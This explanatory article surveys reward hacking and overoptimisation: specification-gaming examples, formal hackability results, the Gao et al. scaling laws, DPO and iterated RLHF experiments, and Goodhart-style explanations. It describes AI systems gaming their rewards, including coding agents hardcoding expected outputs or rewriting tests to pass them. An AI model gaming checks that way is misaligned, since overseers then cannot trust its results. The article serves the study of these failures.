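# Does Reward Hacking Grow with AI Capability? Scaling Trends, Experiments and What They Mean for Oversight

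## What is reward hacking, and what would a scaling law for it be?

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system earns a high score on its objective in a way its designers did not intend. It is most familiar from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned more. The program's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. Training optimises the policy only for reward, so any difference between the reward and what the designers want can shape the policy.

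The standard example of reward hacking comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play in 2016. Most people would understand the aim as finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would still reflect how well the agent raced, so they included the game in an internal benchmark. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the original account, describes how the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to when they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way along the track, its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players.

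The points were the proxy reward, the quantity that training raised. The true reward was the well-run race the designers wanted, which nobody had specified in a form the program could use. Circling the lagoon was the hack. Some researchers prefer the term specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Their team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had collected around 60 cases by then. In one, an agent was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, but it flipped the red block over instead.

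Krakovna and colleagues also gave a reason to expect the problem to grow. A poor learning algorithm may settle for something close to the intended solution because it misses an intricate exploit that a very good algorithm would find. Exact specification would therefore matter more as algorithms improve. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't establish how fast hacking should grow. A stronger system may also be able to do the task properly and so have less to gain from a shortcut.

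### Where a language model's reward comes from

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares the three main sources of reward for large language models. In the oldest, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer a person would prefer. The reward model then scores the language model's output during training. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, which they measure by KL divergence, a statistical distance between the two models' output distributions. A cheaper variant replaces the people with an AI judge and inherits the judge's blind spots.

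For code and mathematics, developers can use automatic checks, such as unit tests or a known final answer. These checks can be fooled because they test only the outcome, though they seem harder to fool than a model of human taste. A program with the expected outputs written into it can pass the same tests as a program that computes them. An agent with access to the test files may also be able to rewrite the tests.

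### Why almost every proxy is open to hacking

How good would a proxy have to be for hacking to be impossible? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal treatment. Write P(π) for the average proxy reward of a policy π, and T(π) for its average true reward. The proxy is hackable if the agent's possible policies include some π and π′ for which

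P(π′) > P(π) and T(π′) < T(π).

A proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. If no such change exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with a true reward of 1 for each room. If the designer rewards only the attic, cleaning it alone earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning the other two rooms earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2. Switching from those two rooms to the attic raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward, so the proxy is hackable. If the designer rewards the attic and the bedroom but forgets the kitchen, the proxy is still incomplete, but it is safe because no switch between sets of rooms raises one reward while lowering the other.

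The better proxy is safe if the robot always either cleans a given room or leaves it alone, but it becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. A robot that tosses a coin, cleaning only the attic on heads and doing nothing on tails, earns an average of 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1. Switching from always cleaning the kitchen to tossing the coin therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

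Skalse and colleagues proved that this is generally the case. A policy's average reward is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy reaches that state and takes that action. Each reward function therefore defines a direction of improvement in the space of these frequencies. If two reward functions rank policies differently, their directions differ, so some small change in the frequencies raises one reward and lowers the other. An agent that can freely set the probabilities of its actions can make that change. The only exceptions are a constant proxy, which teaches the agent nothing, and a proxy that ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. Considering only policies that already score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't help, because the same kind of change is still possible among them.

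The result is weaker for a finite list of policies, where some non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists as long as the policies' frequencies do not all lie on one line. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added this missing condition.) The proxy a designer writes may still be hackable.

The theorem establishes that the opportunity for hacking is nearly always there, but only experiments can show how often training leads to it. Skalse and colleagues warn that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts reversals that nobody fears. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes might in principle solve climate change instead, which would earn a low proxy reward and a very high true one, but training would be very unlikely to find that policy.

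Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, find the test too restrictive and instead define hacking relative to a base policy, such as normal human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A reward qualifies as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the states and actions that the base policy produces, which rules out rewards that were never sensible. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below the threshold set by the base policy.

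The two usages can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Suppose training raises the share of correct programs a coding model writes from 50 to 70 percent, but also leads it to rig the tests in 10 percent of attempts. By the base-policy definition there is no hacking, because the true reward went up. Counting attempts, as experiments on language models usually do, gives a hacking rate of 10 percent.

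### What makes a curve a law

A scaling law is a fitted curve that predicts results outside the range of the data behind it. The best-known ones concern a language model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power law in model size, in the amount of training data and in computing power, with some of the trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. A common form is

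L(C) = E + A × C^(−α),

where C is the computing power spent on training, E is a floor that no amount of computing removes, and the researcher estimates E, A and α from small training runs.

Researchers test a scaling law by training a larger model than those used to fit it. In particle physics, for example, *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law to runs of at most 3 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, then trained five more models with up to 113 times as much computing. The largest error in predicted loss was 0.66 percent.

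Research on reward hacking has at least one result of this kind. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had a language model write up to 1,000 answers to a prompt and kept the one that a reward model scored highest, a procedure called best-of-n sampling. As the number of answers, n, grows, the true quality of the chosen answer first rises and then falls. They chose a formula for this curve before testing it on up to 60,000 answers, and it still held.

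Extrapolation is often less reliable. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), laws fitted to small language models predicted well across one order of magnitude, but further out, fits to different samples of runs diverged because their estimates of the floor varied so much. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) points out that a change in the training method or data can also replace the curve altogether. For hacking, the rate cannot exceed 100 percent, so a rising power law must fail at some point and the curve has to level off. And if behaviour changes abruptly at some threshold of capability, as Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) saw in several simulated environments in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, a smooth curve fitted below the threshold would not predict the change.

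A correlation across released models is much weaker evidence than a scaling law. A line fitted to the cheating rates and benchmark scores of ten commercial models may not predict the eleventh, because models differ in their training data, amount of reinforcement learning and developers' efforts to suppress cheating. A scaling experiment holds these factors fixed and varies one quantity.

Even a long and regular trend across releases can break. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) plots the loss of OpenAI's models against their release dates. On a logarithmic scale, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022, then by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast. Predictions made by extending the earlier line would have been wrong within months.

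### What "capability" and "hacking" can mean

Researchers use "more capable" to mean at least six different things. A system may have more parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, or more training steps. It may be under more optimisation pressure on the same proxy, which researchers measure by the n of best-of-n sampling or by KL divergence. It may write out more reasoning before it answers, or take on tasks that would occupy a person for days instead of minutes. It may also have greater general capability, which Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* measures with an index that combines many benchmarks. Pan and colleagues varied two more quantities, the precision of an agent's actions and the quality of its observations.

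These quantities do not move together. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Yet Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss does not reflect that gain because, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. The effect of added computing also depends on where it is used. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, that a gain that takes 100 times more computing when the model answers takes about 10,000 times more in reinforcement learning.

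This matters for anyone who plots cheating against a general index. Progress on Epoch AI's index nearly doubled in speed in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared and laboratories turned to reinforcement learning. If cheating has risen with the index since then, the cause could mostly be that training rather than capability itself.

Reward hacking can be measured in several ways. When an experimenter can compute the true reward, the plainest measure is how far it falls. For language models, there is seldom a formula for the true reward, so researchers use substitutes, each with a weakness.

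| Measure | What it records | Where it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit rate | Share of attempts in which a model takes the unintended high-scoring route | Falls when the model can solve the task honestly |
| Reward hacking gap | Score on visible tests minus score on hidden tests of the same specification | Counts honest bugs along with deliberate exploits |
| Onset | First training step at which hacking reaches a set share of attempts, usually half | Has no value for a run that never gets there |
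| Sophistication | Number and difficulty of the steps in an exploit | Has no agreed unit |
| Severity | How much harm the exploit does | Rests on rare events, so it needs very many attempts |

"Hacking grows with capability" is therefore a different claim for each pairing of a scale with a measure, and evidence for one pairing may not apply to another. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that a model with a higher exploit rate before training can take longer to reach onset than a model that hardly hacked. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways, but that results on whether they hack more often are mixed. Results can also differ between measures when the scale is the same. Pan and colleagues saw true reward fall in several of their environments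 as networks grew, whereas Gao and colleagues found almost the same gap between proxy and true scores in language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

The exploit rate, the most common of the measures, is how often a model notices a flaw it can use, multiplied by how often it then uses it, which is its propensity. Suppose a weak model finds a usable flaw in 20 percent of attempts and always exploits it, while a strong model finds one in 80 percent of attempts and exploits it a quarter of the time. Both have an exploit rate of 20 percent, so a plot of exploit rate against capability would show a flat line, even though the strong model is able to cheat four times as often and its propensity is a quarter as high.

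## How does true performance change as a reward model is optimised harder?

Training a language model against a reward model improves its true quality at first, but further training eventually reduces it, so developers have to decide when to stop. Researchers call this decline overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues studied when it begins and what affects its timing, and much of the later research copies their design.

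### A gold model in place of human judges

Measuring the curve with human judges would be very expensive, because the effects are small and each point needs many judgements. Gao and colleagues instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. They called it the gold model and treated its score, the gold reward, as the measure of true performance.

A policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the researchers labelled the answer with the higher gold reward as preferred. They held out a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. They scaled the scores so that the starting policy averages 0 and a gain of 1 is one standard deviation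 of gold reward.

The experiments used two optimisation methods. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, without changing the policy. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, here through proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes many small updates towards higher reward.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge" from 10 answers, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. It picked an answer about a tornado from 100, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34, and one about a pothole from 30,000, with a gold reward of 0.55. Results for single prompts are this erratic, and regular curves appear only in averages over many prompts. The pothole answer also got a higher gold reward than the sponge, so the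 gold reward is itself a far from perfect measure of answer quality.

### Measuring the amount of optimisation

Gao and colleagues measured optimisation by the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. For best-of-n sampling they calculated it from n alone:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula can be derived by ranking every answer the policy could write by its proxy score, with u as the share of answers that rank below a given one. For a single random answer, u is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n answers ranks below some level u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n × u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density over best-of-n answers, or log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n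 − (n − 1)/n.

In best-of-n sampling, the reward model picks the highest-scoring of n answers. The resulting KL divergence from the original model is 1.4 nats for 10 answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. Because the divergence grows so slowly with n, OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* recommends best-of-n only for small amounts of optimisation. In tasks such as summarisation, OpenAI's researchers had typically reached about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before true performance began to fall.

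The derivation assumes that the policy never writes the same answer twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is in general only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model that gives one of two answers with equal probability. However many answers it draws, selection can at most make it always give the better one, which is a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the original model. The formula's value, however, grows without limit as more answers are drawn. The formula is close to correct when repeats are unlikely, as they are for long free-form answers.

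This correction matters when comparing best-of-n with another method in nats. It has little effect on what Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve shows. They computed the divergence from n, so the curve still relates gold reward to the number of answers drawn, whatever the true divergence is.

### One law for selection and one for training

KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so Gao and colleagues wrote their laws in terms of its square root, d. For best-of-n sampling, the gain in gold reward over the starting policy is

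R(d) = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it is

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

In both laws, α determines the initial rise and β determines the loss that builds up as optimisation continues. Each method has its own values of α and β.

The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/2β, the peak's position, as the maximum score.) The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β, which is twice as far out as the peak and takes four times as many nats.

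With the invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.2, true performance peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 answers to reach. The gain falls to zero at d = 5.

| Answers drawn (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1 billion | 19.7 | 4.44 | 0.50 |
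| 200 billion | 25.0 | 5.00 | 0 |

In this example, sampling ten answers per prompt achieves nearly three quarters of the largest possible gain, and sampling 60,000 loses only 7 percent of that maximum. Losing the whole gain would take 200 billion answers per prompt. The amount of compute that best-of-n sampling needs therefore gives some protection against severe overoptimisation.

Reinforcement learning has no such limit. Without a penalty, its KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. The slope of its curve is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is β × exp(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.4, which are again invented values, the gain peaks at 1.8 at 20 nats and falls to zero at 148 nats. Because β is inside an exponential, a modest error in estimating it can put the predicted stopping point far from the real one. Lowering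 β from 0.4 to 0.35, for example, moves the peak from 20 nats to 41.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold reward, and it also took more to overoptimise, so a nat of divergence is not equivalent across the two methods. This may be partly because a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds divergence without affecting the gold or proxy score. When they plotted gold reward against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the scores and peaked at a higher gold reward.

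### How well the laws have held up

The best-of-n law passed the advance test described earlier, but the test was easier than the sixtyfold increase in n suggests, because d, the variable in the law, rose only from 2.4 to 3.2. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted the early part of each curve and checked the fit against the later part, but they had already seen the full curves when they chose the formula. They had also tried other formulas, including one with log(1 + d) in place of log d, which extrapolated substantially worse, and a power law, which needed an extra coefficient and came out close to the logarithm.

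They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores. The scores rise roughly in proportion to d, but fits to the early part of the curves underestimated the later part. In practice, a developer sees only the proxy score, so a formula for it would have been useful.

The initial rise now has a theoretical explanation. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) modelled the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They proved that no policy within K nats of the starting policy can gain more than σ√(2K) on average, which is a straight line in d. This fits how the best of n draws from a normal distribution behaves. When n is large, it lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, and log n is close to the KL divergence.

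The slope of the reinforcement learning law becomes infinite as d approaches zero, but no policy could gain that quickly under the bound's assumptions. Gao and colleagues also doubted that the law holds near the starting point. The bound does not explain the fall in true performance, which depends on where the proxy goes wrong.

Other researchers have reproduced the rise and fall with openly available models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a policy of 1.4 billion parameters and a gold model of 7 billion, with up to 12,500 answers to each prompt. In some runs they mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons, to reflect how often human judges often disagree, and overoptimisation still appeared. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports the same rise and fall with PPO in a different family of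 models.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) compared training on a proxy with training on the true reward. In the first few passes through the data, training on the proxy could raise the true reward more. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the proxy and sometimes fell, so a short run can make a flawed reward model look better than a perfect one.

### Reward model size and the KL penalty

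In Gao and colleagues' experiments, both coefficients for best-of-n sampling varied smoothly with the reward model's size, roughly in line with the logarithm of its parameter count. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fit every size, and only β fell as the reward model grew. Researchers could therefore fit the coefficients on small reward models and predict the peak for a larger one. More comparison data also raised gold reward, though the coefficients changed less regularly with the amount of data.

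The widely used KL penalty made little difference to gold reward at any given KL divergence. It made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would, and widened the gap between proxy and gold scores at the same divergence. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result could be especially sensitive to their training settings.

Coste and colleagues' results mostly agree. With a single reward model, they needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimisation, and performance suffered significantly. They did better with an ensemble of five reward models trained on the same data from different random starting points. They rewarded the policy with either the lowest of the five scores or the average score minus an amount that increased with the models' disagreement. With either rule, a penalty weight of 0.01 was enough to prevent overoptimisation in the PPO runs without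 a notable loss of performance. A plain average was less reliable because one badly mistaken reward model can raise it.

### Repeated rounds of feedback

Developers often collect fresh comparisons on the current policy's answers, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues extended their reinforcement learning law to this practice. They supposed that k rounds cover equal distances of d/k, that these distances add up, and that α and β stay the same throughout. Each round then gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

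R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Using k rounds instead of a single round of the same total length adds βd log k to the gain. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, four rounds ending at 20 nats, where a single round peaks, would gain 4.3 instead of 1.8. The formula must fail for large k, because it makes the gain grow without limit. More rounds also bring the distance covered in each one closer to zero, where the underlying law breaks down.

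Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with a 410-million-parameter policy, proxy reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a gold reward model of 7 billion. Their most successful procedure trained each new reward model on all the comparisons so far and restarted the policy from its original state. In the first round, gold reward fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats from that state, but in the fourth it stayed positive. Improvements flattened after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four.

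Restarting the policy departs from Gao and colleagues' assumption that the distances add up. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. They ran every round for a fixed 6,000 steps, so a developer who stopped each round near its peak might get results closer to the formula. Still, the results give little support to the idea that fresh feedback can fix a policy that is already overoptimised.

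### Did the larger policy overoptimise more?

Gao and colleagues tested whether a more capable policy finds a reward model's flaws sooner. They optimised policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy, then repeated the comparison with a 3-billion-parameter proxy. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation. Its KL divergence also rose less over the same number of training steps.

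This surprised the researchers, because changing the reward model's size had clearly shifted the peak. They tentatively suggested that training on a reward model works like updating prior beliefs. The starting policy gives each possible answer a probability, and the reward reweights those probabilities. A larger policy would then start with a more accurate model of how people answer, but would not put more pressure on the proxy.

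The evidence on the effect of policy size is much weaker than the evidence for the two laws. Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes, a factor of five apart, which isn't enough to identify a gradual trend with any confidence, let alone a threshold. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the laws might not hold for models that can.

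The finding that larger policies improve less has since held over a wider range. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) trained policies of 9 to 200 billion parameters against a fixed 32-billion-parameter reward model, and the average improvement shrank from 4.4 to 1.9 percent as the policies grew. Larger policies might improve less because they have less to learn or because they exploit the reward model more, and the average improvement can't distinguish between these explanations.

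### Methods with no separate reward model

Many developers now skip training a separate reward model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), they train the language model directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. A coefficient controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The ratio between an answer's new and old probabilities acts as an implicit reward, so the language model is in effect its own reward model.

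Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found overoptimisation even in methods with no separate score to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, they tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same comparisons. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven settings of the drift coefficient. GPT-4 then judged how often each model's summary beat the one in the dataset. For all three methods, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then declined.

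The decline could start very early. With a weak limit on drift, performance in most runs of the largest model peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. Developers could not have detected the decline from the usual training statistics, because among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy at picking the preferred answer had a discernible relationship with the win rate.

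Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning law fitted these curves well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the same shape as the best-of-n law, fitted about as well, so these results are not evidence for the logarithmic form over the quadratic one. They do show that performance also rises and then falls under direct methods. The coefficients are not comparable with those for a gold model's score, because these curves measure win rate.

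Language model size did matter here. The smallest model drifted furthest under the same settings and overoptimised almost at once, while the largest showed little or no overoptimisation with IPO. This need not conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding, because enlarging the policy in a direct method also enlarges the implicit reward model, and they had found that larger reward models overoptimise less.

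A stronger challenge comes from *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), which kept the two separate. The experiment trained policies of 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to write stories. Throughout training, a separate judge of 4 billion parameters compared new pairs of stories, and the policy learned from its choices by DPO. The gold model had 32 billion parameters.

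When the judge wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, the largest policy reached its best gold rating around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320. The two smallest peaked near the end of the run, at about step 460. The largest policy had the highest peak of the four, but training all four for the same time would have taken it furthest past that peak. When the judge gave only a verdict, larger policies simply scored higher. The two judges were also trained by different methods, so the reasoning itself may not explain the difference.

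These peaks are measured in training steps, whereas Gao and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence. Both results could be right if the largest policy moved further from its starting point with each step. The experiment still shows that policy size can affect when a fixed training schedule becomes harmful, and that this effect depends on the judge.

### The difference between a gold model and people

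Nearly all of these experiments measure true performance with a model's scores instead of human judgement. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their design captures only the mismatch between the proxy and the gold model. It does not measure the mismatch between the gold model and what people want. A proxy trained on the gold model's labels can also inherit its mistakes. If a policy exploits a shared mistake, both scores rise, which looks like real improvement on the plot.

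Raychev and colleagues' stories suggest that this is a practical concern. Their gold model agreed with Reddit readers' votes on 79 percent of held-out pairs of human-written stories, but nobody checked whether it agreed with people about the stories the policies wrote. In one set-up where the gold model preferred the policy trained by the verdict-only judge, 94 percent of that policy's stories at its peak began with the same line. In two such set-ups, a different model compared the best stories from policies trained by each kind of judge. It chose the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 comparisons, close to chance, although the gold model had rated that side well ahead in both set-ups. If people scored the same outputs, their scores could peak earlier than the gold model's.

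## Why do the curves turn down, and how much does more feedback help?

The fitted curves describe how true performance rises and then falls, but they don't explain why it falls. Most explanations start from Goodhart's law, an adage from economics: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separated four effects that go by this name.

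| Effect | Why the proxy and the goal part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors | The top scorer in an exam is usually a little weaker than the score suggests |
| Extremal | The link holds for ordinary scores but not for extreme ones | Longer answers are better up to a point, but a reward model favours ever longer ones |
| Causal | The proxy and the goal share a cause, so raising the proxy directly does nothing for the goal | Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer adds no information |
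| Adversarial | Someone with different aims games the proxy | People who can claim a bounty for dead cobras start breeding cobras |

The two examples about answer length come from Gao and colleagues, who had seen trained models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

### Why ordinary noise cannot reverse the gains

Any inexact proxy produces regressional effects, but they are also the mildest of the four. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward X plus an independent error Z, and both follow normal distributions with mean zero. Among answers with proxy score s, the average true reward is

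s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the error has the same variance as the true reward, answers with a proxy score of 4 have an average true reward of 2. If the error has three times the variance, their average true reward is 1. For a given error variance, the average true reward is a fixed positive fraction of the proxy score, so a higher proxy score still means a higher true reward on average.

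Gao and colleagues concluded that something other than this kind of noise must make gold reward fall, and they mainly blame extremal effects. As optimisation continues, the answers look less like those the reward model learned from, and the model's scores become less reliable. On this reading, noise makes gold reward rise less steeply than the proxy score at first, while extremal effects account for most of β, the coefficient behind the later loss. Repeated rounds of feedback would then reduce only the extremal loss, because their benefit in the formula depends on β alone.

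The error may also be correlated with the true reward. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out this case for normal distributions, where the fraction becomes

(Var(X) + Cov(X, Z)) / (Var(X) + Var(Z) + 2 Cov(X, Z)).

They proved that the true reward still rises without limit if its variance exceeds the error's. The fraction can be negative if the error varies more than the true reward and the proxy strongly overrates bad answers, but then the true reward falls from the start. Either way, the relationship is a straight line. The curve can rise and then fall only if the errors are not normal or their size depends on the quality of the answer.

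### Heavy-tailed errors

An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Very large errors are rare in such a distribution, but not negligible. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that limiting KL divergence does not protect the true reward when errors are heavy-tailed.

For example, suppose the chance that an answer's proxy score exceeds t is 1/t³, for any t above 1. If a policy behaves as before except that one answer in 100,000 scores over a million, its average score rises by more than 10. The KL divergence is roughly the frequency of these rare answers times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability has increased. That probability has risen from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵, so the divergence is about 10⁻⁵ × ln 10¹³, or 0.0003 nats. If the scores were normal with a standard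 deviation of 1, an average gain of 10 would take at least 50 nats.

If the true reward is light-tailed, such a small divergence leaves it almost unchanged, so the proxy score can rise without limit while the model gets no better. The proof covers language models, where each step adds a token and the score depends only on the finished text. Although the result is called "catastrophic Goodhart", the true reward ends up near its starting level rather than far below it.

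The opposite result holds when the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward. In that case, relaxing the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit, provided the true reward has no upper limit.

Kwa and colleagues found the same division for selection, where a developer keeps only answers above some proxy score. If the errors are heavy-tailed and independent of the true reward, the average true reward returns to its starting level as the threshold rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) that the tail of the error determines whether over-optimisation is useless or harmful. The result can be worse when the errors depend on the true reward. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a case in which the largest errors fall on the least valuable answers, so selection drives the true reward to its minimum.

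The theorem about KL limits requires heavy-tailed errors, and the evidence for them in reward models is weak. Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to score 30,000 strings of random tokens. They also used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except for the larger model's scores on random strings, which were ambiguous. The researchers then searched for strings with unusually high scores. A policy that gave the best one as its answer 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average score.

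These tests could easily miss a heavy tail. The policy in the example above relied on answers with an original probability of 10⁻¹⁸, which no sample of 30,000 would contain, and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings. Other rewards are known to be heavy-tailed, such as the profits of a stock-trading agent, and capping those profits would leave the agent indifferent to very large gains and losses.

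The theorem also shows only that bad policies exist within the KL limit, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that training with a KL penalty would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence, which could still improve the true reward. The problem cannot occur if the reward is bounded.

If reward models have light-tailed errors, something else must explain the falls that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on the true quality of the answer. In an example of theirs, true quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact for answers more than 1 away from the average, but for those in between it adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. This error is unbiased and light-tailed. Keeping only answers that score above 1 raises average true quality from 0 to 0.74, but keeping only those that score above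 3 lowers it to 0.34, because most of them are middling answers with lucky errors. With still higher thresholds, the average slowly climbs towards 1. (The paper mistakenly gives the limit as 0.)

### Why the proxy and the true reward agree at first

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) offers a geometric explanation that doesn't require random error. It builds on the picture behind Skalse and colleagues' theorem, in which policies are points and reward functions are directions. With finitely many states and actions, the possible points fill a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Training moves the policy through this solid in roughly the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest.

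A walker in a fenced field faces the same problem in two dimensions. The walker is told to go as far north as possible, but the designer wants progress in a direction 50 degrees west of north. In the open field, each metre north brings 0.64 metres of the progress the designer wants. Then the walker reaches a fence that runs 60 degrees east of north and follows it. Each metre along the fence gains half a metre northwards but loses 0.34 metres in the designer's direction. The fence blocks the moves that served both goals, though the goals themselves haven't changed.

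Reaching a boundary doesn't always cause the true reward to fall, since a fence at another angle might have turned the walker towards the designer's goal. A fall becomes more likely as training goes on, because the policy meets one boundary after another, and each turn leaves it a direction in which the proxy rises more slowly. A smaller angle between the proxy and true rewards makes a fall less likely.

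Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule from this. Suppose the developer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. A step at an angle ψ to the proxy direction is then at most ψ + θ from the true direction, and it cannot lower the true reward if that sum is no more than 90 degrees. The proxy gain per unit of distance is proportional to cos ψ, so the developer should stop when it falls below sin θ times its greatest possible value. For the walker, the threshold is sin 50°, or about 0.77 metres of northward progress per metre walked. The walker should therefore continue across the open field, where each metre walked gains 1 metre, and stop at the fence, where it gains only 0.5.

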